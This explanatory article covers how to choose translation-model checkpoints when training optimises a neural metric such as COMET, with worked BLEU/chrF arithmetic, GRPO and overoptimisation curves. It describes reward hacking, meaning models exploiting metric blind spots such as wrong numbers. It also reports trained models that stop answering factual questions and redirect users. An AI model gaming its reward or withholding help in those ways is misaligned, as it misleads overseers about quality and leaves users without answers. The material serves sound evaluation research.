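# Choosing training checkpoints with rule-based metrics when the training objective is a neural metric

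## What is a checkpoint, and how does a neural metric become a training objective?

Checkpoint selection means choosing which saved version of a model to keep. A neural network consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts over thousands of small steps. At intervals, the training program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which is a complete, usable model. A long run can produce hundreds of checkpoints. To choose one, developers usually run them all on the same examples and keep the one with the best score.

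Choosing a score for comparing checkpoints is harder when the system has been trained to raise a score. Most research on this problem comes from machine translation, where developers can train a system to do well on a neural metric, a second network that predicts how people would rate a translation. Rule-based metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, are older and use a fixed formula to compare the translation with one written by a person. A system can score higher on a neural metric without translating any better, so developers may train with the neural metric but choose the checkpoint by some other measure.

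### Validation sets, test sets and the last checkpoint

A model can reproduce its training examples without having learned anything general, so developers compare checkpoints on examples kept out of training. These form the validation set, which many papers call the development set. If someone scores 200 checkpoints on the same hundred sentences, the highest score is partly due to luck, which will not carry over to new sentences. Developers therefore keep a separate test set, which they don't use until they have chosen a checkpoint, and publish the score from that set. In *MBR and QE Finetuning*, Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023) used the 2021 news test set from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, as their validation set for picking checkpoints, and reported all their results on the 2022 set.

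The last checkpoint has had the most training, but it is often not the best. In ordinary overfitting, the model keeps improving on its training examples while it slowly gets worse on everything else. Training on a metric's score can go wrong much faster. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, trained NLLB-200, a translation model for some 200 languages, to raise a score computed by two neural networks, and evaluated it every 50 steps on 100 sentences. For Tibetan, the smaller version of the model started at 23.4 points of chrF++, a rule-based score that runs from 0 to 100. The best checkpoint of a 10,000-step run scored about 2.5 points higher. Without early stopping (ending the run once the validation score stops rising), the score fell below 2. In a separate run from Spanish into Yoruba, the final checkpoint was 3.4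 points worse than the model before fine-tuning, and the best one was 0.1 points better. In both cases, whether the method appeared to work depended on which checkpoint was chosen.

### BLEU and chrF by hand

Both formulas need a reference, a human translation of the same source sentence. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed counting how many short word sequences in the output also occur in the reference. A sequence of *n* words is an *n*-gram, and the precision $p_n$ is the share of the output's *n*-grams that match one in the reference. Each occurrence in the reference can be matched only once, so repeating a word more often than the reference does adds no matches. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", which contains "the" twice, the output "the the the the the the the" has a single-word precision of 2/7.

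Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since the two words "of the" match almost any English reference that contains them. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty BP, which depends on the output length $c$ and the reference length $r$:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4}\log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

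The exponential of the averaged logarithms is the geometric mean of the four precisions. If any of the four is zero, the score is zero.

chrF works on characters instead of words and adds recall, the share of the reference's *n*-grams that turn up in the output. It averages precision over sequences of one to six characters to get $P$, does the same for recall to get $R$, and combines the two:

$$\text{chrF}_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P \cdot R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

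The usual setting is $\beta = 2$, which gives recall twice the weight of precision. *CHRF++* (Popović, 2017) added single words and word pairs to the average, and the extended version is called chrF++. On WMT data, the additions raised the mean correlation with human ratings from 0.574 to 0.585.

Ignoring spaces, the output "the cat is on the mat" has 16 characters and the reference "a cat is on the mat" has 14.

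| Sequence | Matches | Total in output | Total in reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 words | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 words | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 words | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 character | 13 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 characters | 12 | 15 | 13 |
| 3 characters | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 characters | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| 5 characters | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| 6 characters | 8 | 11 | 9 |

For BLEU, the precisions for sequences of one to four words multiply to 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the fourth root of 1/3 is 0.760. Both sentences have six words, so the brevity penalty is 1 and leaves the score unchanged. TorchMetrics' documentation page *Sacre BLEU Score* shows 0.7598 for the same output. Its example has a second reference, which changes none of the counts.

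For chrF, the six character rows give an average precision of 0.774 and an average recall of 0.911, which the formula combines into a score of 0.880. chrF++ also includes the first two word rows, which changes precision to 0.785, recall to 0.887 and the score to 0.865. SacreBLEU, the standard program for these metrics, multiplies scores by 100, so it would show BLEU as 76.0, chrF as 88.0 and chrF++ as 86.5. One wrong article lowers BLEU by 24 points here because it spoils a sequence at every length, and a six-word sentence has few sequences.

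BLEU is a score for a whole set of sentences. Papineni and colleagues add up the counts over the entire test corpus before dividing, and they warn that scores on individual sentences will often differ from human judgement. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points between common configurations, mainly because they split and normalise the reference text differently, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. Checkpoints from one training run can still be compared if they are all scored with the same settings.

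### How a neural metric learns from ratings

A neural metric has no formula for quality, and needs examples of translations with human ratings attached. WMT has collected such ratings for years. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, describe three kinds:

- In direct assessment (DA), mostly non-expert raters give each translation a number from 0 to 100.
- In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark the errors. A minor error generally counts 1 and a major error 5, so a lower total is better.
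- In Error Span Analysis (ESA), expert raters mark errors and then also give an overall number from 0 to 100.

DA ratings exist for nearly 50 language pairs, MQM ratings for only seven.

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, showed one way to turn such ratings into a metric. A pretrained multilingual language model converts the source sentence, the output and the reference into three lists of numbers of equal length, $s$, $h$ and $r$. The program multiplies $h$ element by element with $s$ and with $r$, takes the absolute differences $|h-s|$ and $|h-r|$, and joins these four results to $h$ and $r$ in one long list. A small network maps the list to a single number, the predicted rating $\hat{q}$. Training then adjusts the weights to make the mean squared error against the human ratings $q$ as small as possible:

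$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{q}_i - q_i)^2$$

Another COMET variant is trained on rankings and learns to place the better of two translations closer to the source and the reference than the worse one. The COMET models were attractive because they agreed with human judgements better than BLEU and chrF did. On English–German translations from WMT 2019, the rank correlation with human judgements of individual sentences was 0.248 for BLEU, 0.321 for chrF, and between 0.383 and 0.427 for the three COMET models.

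Google trains its MetricX metrics by regression in two stages, first on the plentiful DA ratings and then on the scarcer MQM ratings. As a result, *MetricX-24* (2024) produces a score from 0 to 25, where lower is better, as with MQM. Its successor, MetricX-25, mixes DA and MQM ratings in the second stage. It also drops the upper limit because the errors in a long passage can total more than 25 points.

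A neural metric is itself a checkpoint that its developers chose. Juraska and colleagues chose theirs for its agreement with human ratings from WMT 2024, though that agreement is only partial. On English–German, their main model scored 85.8% on a measure of how well it ranks translation systems and 55.5% on a stricter measure for individual translations, which also takes ties into account.

Neural metrics differ in what they take as input, which limits where developers can use them. COMET-22 takes the source, the output and a reference, while BLEURT compares the output with a reference. Quality estimation (QE) metrics such as COMET-Kiwi take only the source and the output, so developers can use them to train on any text in the source language, even if nobody has translated it. The main MetricX-25 model accepts input with or without a reference. BLEURT has no QE version. Both COMET models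 return values between 0 and 1, where higher is better (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*).

### Three ways into training

Ordinary translation training does not use a metric. The model receives a source sentence and a human translation, and each training step raises the probability that the model assigns to the words of that translation. A metric is harder to train on because it scores a finished sentence. The model must choose discrete words to produce that sentence, and the gradients used in training cannot be computed through those choices. Known methods get around this problem in much the same way. The model generates several translations, the metric scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

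**Minimum risk training** does this inside the loss function, the quantity that training reduces. Shen and colleagues proposed it in 2015, and Finkelstein and colleagues summarise the procedure. It starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary training. For each source sentence $x$ the model samples $N$ translations $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and the metric $u$ scores each against the reference $r$. Each score then counts in proportion to the probability $p_\theta$ that the model gives to the sample:

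$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i \mid x)\; u(y_i, r)$$

The loss falls when the model gives more probability to high-scoring samples. Shen and colleagues used only BLEU as $u$. Their gains were modest, and training was unstable and took a lot of compute. The procedure doesn't depend on BLEU, though, and using COMET-22 as $u$ makes the neural metric the training objective.

**Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)** comes from reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards outputs with higher rewards. The setup of Garcia-Estrada and colleagues shows the steps. For each English sentence the model samples $K = 12$ translations. The reward for each is the average of two numbers, the COMET-Kiwi score and a similarity score from LaBSE, a network that places sentences with the same meaning in different languages close together. Neither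 needs a reference. The program then compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group to obtain an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r}) + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\text{std}(\mathbf{r})$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ prevents division by zero. Translations with above-average rewards have positive advantages and become more probable, while those with below-average rewards become less probable. If a group of four translations has rewards of 0.80, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60, the mean is 0.70, the standard deviation is about 0.071, and the best translation gets an advantage of about 1.41.

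The update itself has a limit built in. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of translation $i$ under the current model, divided by its probability under the model before fine-tuning. The loss is

$$L_{\text{clip}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A_i\big)$$

so once a good translation has become 20% more probable than it was, pushing it further brings no benefit. A second term, the KL penalty, grows as the model drifts away from its starting point. In this study it made little difference, and runs without it did about as well.

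Garcia-Estrada and colleagues also trace the collapse in Tibetan to the division by the standard deviation. Late in training, all the samples in a group earn nearly the same reward. If the four rewards above were 0.701, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.699, the gaps would be a hundred times smaller, but the best translation would still get an advantage of about 1.24. A difference that is probably noise in the metric would then produce an almost full-sized update. The safeguard $\varepsilon$ was enough for runs of 3,000 steps on English sources but failed at 10,000.

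**Fine-tuning on selected outputs** keeps the metric out of the loss altogether. It builds on two methods of decoding, the step in which a trained model turns its probabilities into an actual translation. Both begin with a set $\mathcal{H}$ of sampled candidates, 256 per source sentence in the work of Finkelstein and colleagues. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding has no human reference to hand, so it treats the candidates as references for one another. If the set holds $n$ candidates $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the average score of candidate $h_i$ is

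$$\bar{u}(h_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u(h_i, h_j)$$

and MBR decoding returns the candidate with the highest average. The winner is the one closest to all the others, with the metric $u$ as the measure of closeness. QE reranking is simpler. A QE metric scores each candidate against the source $s$, and the highest score wins:

$$h^{\text{qe}} = \arg\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} u(h, s)$$

With 256 candidates, QE reranking takes 256 metric calls per sentence, while MBR decoding takes about 65,000 because it scores each candidate against all the others.

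Few services have enough compute to do this for every user request, so Finkelstein and colleagues did it once, ahead of time. A teacher model translates a large body of text, using MBR decoding or QE reranking to choose among its candidates. A student model then trains on the chosen translations as it would on human ones. The teacher can be the same model as the student or a larger one. After training, the student needs only a decoding method that takes little compute. ReST, a related method from Gulcehre and colleagues, keeps every sample whose QE score clears a threshold, gives more weight to the better ones, and raises the threshold each round.

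In this last arrangement, every target sentence is chosen because a metric scored it highest, so the student learns the metric's errors along with its correct judgments. The metric's role is easy to overlook because the training code contains only the standard loss.

### Three jobs and four candidates

A metric can serve three purposes. The training metric is the one that training aims to increase, whether through the loss, the reward or the choice of training sentences. The selection metric is used to choose which checkpoint to keep. The reporting metric is used for the published results. The same metric can serve more than one of these purposes, and papers do not always state which metric was used for each.

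Finkelstein and colleagues chose all checkpoints by BLEURT on the development set. For the models fine-tuned on MBR outputs, they had also used BLEURT to pick the training sentences. For the models fine-tuned on QE outputs, they had picked the sentences with a version of MetricX, so training and selection used different neural metrics. They did not trust BLEURT or MetricX to measure quality without bias, a problem known as metric interference, so they relied on a 2020 version of COMET and checked it with MQM ratings from nine professional translators.

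The GRPO study used COMET-Kiwi and LaBSE as its training objective. It reported results mainly in chrF++, along with BLEU, COMET-22, BERTScore (another neural metric) and a small human preference test. The results come from the "best" checkpoint, but Garcia-Estrada and colleagues do not state outright which score they used to choose it.

There are four ways to select a checkpoint. The easiest to set up is to apply the training metric to validation sentences that the model has not trained on, because the software is already running. If the training metric is a QE metric, the validation set needs no references. Using unseen sentences guards against rewarding memorisation, but the score still comes from the same metric that the model has been trained to increase.

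Another option is to choose the checkpoint with a different neural metric, such as MetricX for a model trained with COMET-Kiwi. This requires running a second large network on the output of every checkpoint. How much the two metrics differ depends on what they were trained on. BLEURT and the 2020 COMET, for example, were trained on the same human ratings.

A rule-based metric such as BLEU or chrF is fast to compute and is not trained on human ratings. However, it needs a human translation of every validation sentence, even when training used none. Translating a validation set of a hundred sentences is a small job for a translator, if one is available for the language.

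The remaining option is to use human ratings, which all the neural metrics are meant to predict. But a run of 10,000 steps with an evaluation every 50 steps produces 200 checkpoints, and rating 100 sentences from each would mean rating 20,000 translations for a single run. In practice, human raters can compare only a handful of checkpoints, so an automatic metric is needed to shortlist them.

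## Why should the metric being optimised not pick its own checkpoint?

Some developers use the training metric itself to choose a checkpoint. *PragReST* (2026), a method for training language models to understand implied meaning, keeps the checkpoint with the highest training reward on fresh questions. But fresh questions don't correct the metric's mistakes, and training on the metric makes them a growing part of the score.

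### The three parts of a validation score

Let $S_m(t)$ be the score that metric $m$ gives to checkpoint $t$ on the validation set. It has three parts:

$$S_m(t) = Q(t) + b_m(t) + \varepsilon_m(t)$$

$Q(t)$ is true quality, the average rating careful human judges would give the checkpoint's translations of all the sentences it might be given. $b_m(t)$ is the metric's systematic error, or how much it overrates or underrates those translations on average. $\varepsilon_m(t)$ is sampling noise, which depends on which sentences are in the validation set.

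More validation sentences shrink only the noise. If the scores of single sentences have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the noise in the average of $n$ sentences has a standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma = 15$ points, that is 1.5 points for 100 sentences and 0.15 for 10,000. A metric that overrates a checkpoint by 5 points on average will do so on either set. (Taking the highest of many noisy scores adds a bias of its own, which a larger set does reduce.)

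A systematic error in the metric does not affect checkpoint selection if it stays the same throughout the run. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) points out that a metric equal to true quality plus a constant ranks everything correctly. Wahi suggests measuring the gap between metric and quality at the starting model and subtracting it from the gap later in the run. The remainder is the error that optimisation has added, and only this error can change which checkpoint ranks first.

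Training increases the metric's error because the reward doesn't separate quality from error. Suppose the model samples two translations of a sentence. One deserves 75 points and gets 75, while the other deserves 70 and gets 80. Both minimum risk training and GRPO will make the second one more likely. If the metric overrates it for some general feature, such as ornate wording, the model becomes more ornate everywhere. Unlike a memorised translation, ornate wording also raises the score on validation sentences, so held-out data cannot replace a held-out metric.

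Wang, Du and colleagues measured this growth in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026). They trained small language models to score higher on a reward model, a neural metric for a language model's answers. Every ten steps they collected answers to 500 held-out prompts and scored them with the same reward model and two larger ones, using the average of the larger two as a proxy for true quality. In one run, the share of the reward gain that the larger models did not confirm rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600.

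### A run with six checkpoints

The table shows an invented run in which checkpoint 1 is the model before metric training. Scores range from 0 to 100, with the systematic error in brackets, and the validation set is so large that the scores contain no noise. Bold marks the highest value in each column.

| Checkpoint | True quality | Training metric | Second neural metric | Rule-based metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
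| 1 | 70 | 70 (0) | 70 (0) | 40 (−30) |
| 2 | 74 | 76 (+2) | 75 (+1) | **44** (−30) |
| 3 | **75** | 80 (+5) | 77 (+2) | 43 (−32) |
| 4 | 73 | 83 (+10) | **78** (+5) | 42 (−31) |
| 5 | 70 | 86 (+16) | 77 (+7) | 39 (−31) |
| 6 | 66 | **89** (+23) | 76 (+10) | 35 (−31) |

The training metric rises throughout, so it selects checkpoint 6, where it has gained 19 points although the model is 4 points worse than before training. The second neural metric shares some of the training metric's errors and selects checkpoint 4, which is 2 points below the best. The rule-based metric selects checkpoint 2, which is 1 point below the best. It underrates checkpoint 3 slightly more than the other checkpoints, which could happen if the model has started to paraphrase. No metric selects checkpoint 3, the best one, and a bigger validation set would not help.

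The rule-based metric has the largest error at almost every checkpoint, about 30 points, and still makes the best choice because its error hardly changes. If $t^*$ is the best checkpoint, a metric puts another checkpoint $t$ above it only when

$$b_m(t) - b_m(t^*) > Q(t^*) - Q(t)$$

A metric prefers a worse checkpoint only when its error rises by more than quality falls. The training metric's error grows by 18 points between checkpoints 3 and 6, enough to outweigh a 9-point loss of quality. The rule-based metric's error never varies by more than 2 points, so the checkpoint it selects can be at most 2 points worse than the best one.

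Another metric is therefore a safer choice than the training metric if its errors do not grow during the run in the same way. A metric can agree with human judges in general without having this property. COMET's higher correlations with human ratings, described above, came from translations submitted to WMT in 2019, a year before COMET appeared. None of those systems could have trained on COMET, so the correlations are little evidence of how well it ranks the checkpoints of a model that has. A metric with a fixed formula can also become less accurate during a run. If training pushed a model towards freer but better translations, a metric that counts matching characters would increasingly underrate it.

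### Wrong numbers and names in COMET

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for mistakes that COMET barely penalises. Working between German and English, they sampled 100 translations per sentence and used MBR decoding to choose the one closest to the others, as measured by COMET, chrF++ or BLEU. For a German sentence about a musician who left a band in 1970, MBR decoding with COMET chose a translation that said 1980. In such cases, most of the samples they compared had the right number.

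They then counted number errors across the test set and checked them by hand. Genuine errors made up 4.4% of all numbers in the sources and chosen translations with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained on MQM ratings. The candidates were the same each time, so the difference came from the metric used to choose among them.

A second experiment isolated the cause. Amrhein and Sennrich took a human translation, changed one detail, and recorded how far its average COMET score fell when they compared it with the 100 samples. These are the results from German into English:

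| Change to the translation | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| One digit replaced in a number | −0.024 |
| One letter replaced in a name | −0.056 |
| One letter replaced in an ordinary noun | −0.270 |
| Whole number replaced | −0.064 |
| Whole name replaced | −0.122 |
| Whole noun replaced | −0.320 |

A typing error in a noun was penalised about eleven times as heavily as a wrong digit, though the wrong digit is more likely to mislead a reader. Because samples are poor substitutes for references, the test was repeated on ordinary machine translations with two human references. The penalties grew, but a wrong digit was still penalised only a tenth as heavily as a wrong letter in a noun. BLEU and chrF, by contrast, reacted more strongly to errors in numbers and names than to errors in nouns.

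COMET's training ratings may have included too few such errors. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained it with about 61,000 extra examples with planted errors and lower ratings. This helped, but even with the heaviest penalty, the retrained version remained much less sensitive to a replaced digit than to a replaced letter in a noun. *The Inside Story* (2023) offers another explanation, based on COMET's design. COMET encodes the source, the output and the reference separately, and the encodings of 1970 and 1980 may be almost alike. Metrics that process the sentences together located such errors more easily.

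These experiments concern decoding, so applying them to checkpoints is an inference. A model trained to raise COMET would lose little reward for a wrong year. If it began to get more years wrong, its COMET score on validation sentences would barely fall, and a slight gain in fluency could outweigh the drop. How often this happens is less clear. Amrhein and Sennrich studied one metric and one language pair, and found fewer number errors in translations from beam search, a standard decoding method that looks for the most probable sentence. They chose the checkpoint of their own translation model by BLEU, although they had trained that model in the ordinary way.

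Newer metrics catch more of these errors. *xCOMET* (2023) introduces a successor to COMET that also marks the words it judges wrong, and tests it on good translations in which a number or name has been swapped. On Chinese–English, the larger version reported no error in about 3% of the translations with a swapped number and 7% of those with a swapped name. The typical score fell by around 20 points out of 100.

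Independent tests give more mixed results. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) tested COMET-Kiwi, which made up half of the reward in the GRPO study above, on 1,850 English–Greek pairs. The metric scored the correct translation higher in 94.5% of all pairs, but in only 72% of those with a wrong date or time. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) reports weaknesses with tense and substituted titles, and finds no metric reliable for every type of error.

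In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) put wrong names in the reference and left the translation unchanged. The score should fall, but it rose in 27% of segments for the largest xCOMET, 23% for the largest MetricX-24, and 98% for chrF or chrF++, depending on the language. A rule-based metric can therefore be more sensitive than a neural metric to a wrong name in the translation and still do far worse when the wrong name is in the reference.

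### The overoptimisation curve

Training can exploit blind spots like these. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens to quality when it does. They worked with language models that follow instructions. Human ratings for every stage of every run would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train smaller reward models. They then trained a language model to raise its score from one of the smaller models, and tracked its scores from both that model and the gold model.

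They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the model had moved from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probability that the trained model $\pi$ gives its own answers with the probability that the initial model gave them:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right], \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The distance $d$ therefore grows at a fairly steady rate during training and can serve as a clock for the run. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that this curve fitted the gold score, measured from zero at the starting model:

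$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ governs the early gain, and $\beta$ governs how quickly overoptimisation eats it up. To find the peak, set the slope to zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The second derivative is $-\beta/d$, which is negative, so this is a maximum. The gain there is $R(d^*) = \beta d^*$. The gain returns to zero where $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, which is $e \approx 2.72$ times the peak distance, whatever the constants are.

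With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain peaks at 1.36, when $d = e \approx 2.72$. By $d = e^2 \approx 7.39$ the model is no better than when it started, and after that it is worse. If $d$ grew in proportion to training steps, a run that peaked at step 1,000 would have lost its whole gain by about step 2,700. The curve is fairly flat near the peak. The gain is 1.31 at $d = 2$ and 1.23 at $d = 4$, so every checkpoint in between keeps at least 90% of the possible improvement. A selection metric therefore does not have to find the exact peak, as long as it avoids the end of the run, which a training metric that keeps rising will always select.

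Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ could stay the same for all sizes. Because $\beta$ is in the exponent of the formula for the peak, a small decrease in $\beta$ moves the peak a long way. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d = 2.72$ (a KL of 7.4) to $d = 4.48$ (a KL of 20).

Why does quality fall at all, rather than just level off? Gao and colleagues show that purely random errors would not be enough. Suppose the metric equals true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. The expected gain in quality for each extra point on the metric is then

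$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If quality and the metric's error have equal variances, half of any gain on the metric is real. The metric exaggerates progress, but quality never falls as the score rises, so the best checkpoint still has the highest score. Quality can decline only if the error takes some other form. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to answers outside the range of the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

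### Later tests of the curve

The evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the formula. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after trying several shapes, and they note that it probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fit about as well as the formula, so the data support a rise and fall but not the logarithm specifically.

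Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the early part of the curve. In their mathematical model, the best possible gain in quality grows with the square root of KL until KL reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. Further drift brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Each tenfold increase in comparisons therefore extends the safe range by only the same fixed amount. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fit this well, but involved selecting or reweighting a fixed model's outputs rather than training a model.

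*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example from actual training. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with a small language model marking its answers against a checklist. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one from another company scored answers to a separate set of questions. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of 600 and then declined. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge would only shift its curve up or down, so it could not make one curve fall while the other rose. They concede that the stronger judge's errors might also change as the model changes. The same doubt applies to Gao and colleagues' gold model, since people did not rate the checkpoints in either study.

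In the run described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed level while the reward kept climbing. The formula predicts that the gold score would fall after its peak. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty in their training.

### When the training metric does no harm

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) studies methods such as best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. It proves that, under certain assumptions, true quality changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. Rising and then falling is therefore only one of four possible patterns. Quality can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

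If training runs follow the same patterns, the training metric chooses the right checkpoint whenever quality improves steadily. If quality declines from the start, the best checkpoint is the model before metric training, so developers should include it among the candidates. If quality falls and then rises, developers who end the run at the first drop would miss the later gain, even with a perfect selection metric.

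A short run can show steady improvement only because it ends before the peak. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, both judges' scores rose in the first phase, and choosing a checkpoint by the training judge's score would have done little harm up to about step 240. But the training judge's curve did not show the peak.

"Short" has no fixed meaning either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a legal reasoning model through a GRPO run of 476 steps. The model's accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, less than a tenth of the way through the run. Over the same steps, the training reward rose and the logged KL stayed below 0.01. The test had only 84 questions, so the drop was from 42 correct answers to 28.

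Strong regularisation, which keeps the model close to its starting point, can also make it harmless to choose checkpoints with the training metric. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected quality in much the same way as stopping early. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the gold score fell by at most 0.007 standard deviations from its peak under stronger penalties, and by 0.067 under a looser one. When the score stays that close to its peak, the last checkpoint is about as good as any other.

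The protection depends on how the metric's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that a KL penalty can work when very large errors are extremely rare. When they are more common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty and be no better than before training. In the reward models the paper examined, very large errors appeared to be extremely rare.

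An average can also stay level while a model's behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues asked their models neutral factual questions before and after training. Of two kinds of model trained on the same reward model, one went from leaving 10% of the questions unanswered to leaving 67%, and the other went from 21% to 98%. Instead of answering, they usually explained how the user could look up the answer.

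## What happens in real runs when the training metric rises?

In the GRPO study of NLLB-200 described earlier, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained the 600-million- and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of the model to translate from English into 13 languages. A short schedule of about 3,000 steps used about 1,000 English sentences from the development set of FLORES-200, a benchmark that has the same sentences in about 200 languages. A long schedule of 10,000 steps used 10,000 sentences of English news. The test set was another 1,012 sentences from FLORES-200.

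At the best checkpoint, the method looks dependable. All 26 models from the short schedule beat the original NLLB-200 in chrF++, by 0.08 to 5.03 points, as did 24 of the 26 from the long schedule. By the end of training, however, the Tibetan and Yoruba runs mentioned earlier had collapsed, as had the larger Tibetan model.

| Run | Before training | Best checkpoint | End of run |
|---|---|---|---|
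| English–Tibetan, smaller model, long schedule | 23.37 | 25.84 | below 2 |
| English–Tibetan, larger model, long schedule | 26.45 | 27.13 | below 2 |
| Spanish–Yoruba, smaller model, short schedule | 21.50 | 21.61 | 18.07 |

In Tibetan, early stopping saved a real gain for the smaller model. In Yoruba there was almost nothing to save.

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues call checkpoint selection a required part of the method, but they don't name the selection metric or say where the 100 validation sentences came from. The short schedule had already used nearly the whole development set for training. If the 100 sentences came from the test set, the reported gains include some luck. On the long schedule, two of the "best" checkpoints scored slightly below the original model on the test set, Arabic by 0.13 points and Yoruba by 0.12. That could not have happened if they had chosen checkpoints by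 chrF++ on the full test set, with the original model among the candidates.

A small human study compared the smaller model's translations before and after training on the short schedule. One bilingual rater per language judged up to 50 pairs without knowing which translation was which. For Traditional Chinese, where chrF++ had risen by 3.94 points, the rater preferred the trained model in 68% of pairs and the original in 8%. Part of this gain may come from correcting a known flaw in NLLB-200, which mixes Traditional and Simplified characters. For Bengali, chrF++ had risen by 1.98 points, but the rater preferred the original in 14 pairs and the trained model in 9, with 22 ties. For Turkish and Polish, where chrF++ had risen less, preferences were about evenly split.

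Garcia-Estrada and colleagues conclude that readers rarely notice gains of less than two points. But each of these three languages had only one rater and 23 to 42 decided pairs, so the study could easily have missed a modest preference. Nobody rated Tibetan or Yoruba, so the only evidence of collapse in either language is chrF++, though a score below 2 leaves little doubt.

### Reward variance collapse

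Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute the collapses to what they call reward variance collapse. Training makes the model more certain, so the 12 translations it samples for a sentence become more alike and earn almost equal rewards. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of these rewards, so meaningless differences between them produce large updates. Over thousands of steps, these updates lead the model to produce degenerate text.

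The formula also explains why a model might not recover. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the advantages don't reflect the overall reward level. Twelve bad translations can produce advantages just as large as twelve good ones, and the model gets no signal that the whole group has become worse.

The small constant $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ in the divisor is meant to prevent this, but it has little effect until the rewards are nearly identical. A translation whose reward is one standard deviation $s$ above the average gets an advantage of $s/(s+\varepsilon)$. That is 0.99 when $s$ is 0.01, and still 0.91 when $s$ is 0.001, a spread that is probably meaningless on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage falls to 0.50 when $s$ equals $\varepsilon$, and to 0.09 when $s$ is a tenth of $\varepsilon$. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues say the damage happens when the standard deviation approaches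 $\varepsilon$, but by their own formula the updates are already weakening at that point. The damage is more likely to happen earlier, when $s$ is small but still well above $\varepsilon$.

*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) describes what happens after that period in models that learn to operate phone apps. When the rewards in a group are identical or nearly identical, the advantages shrink towards zero and the model stops learning from that group. Losing variance can therefore stall a run or wreck it, depending on how much variance is lost.

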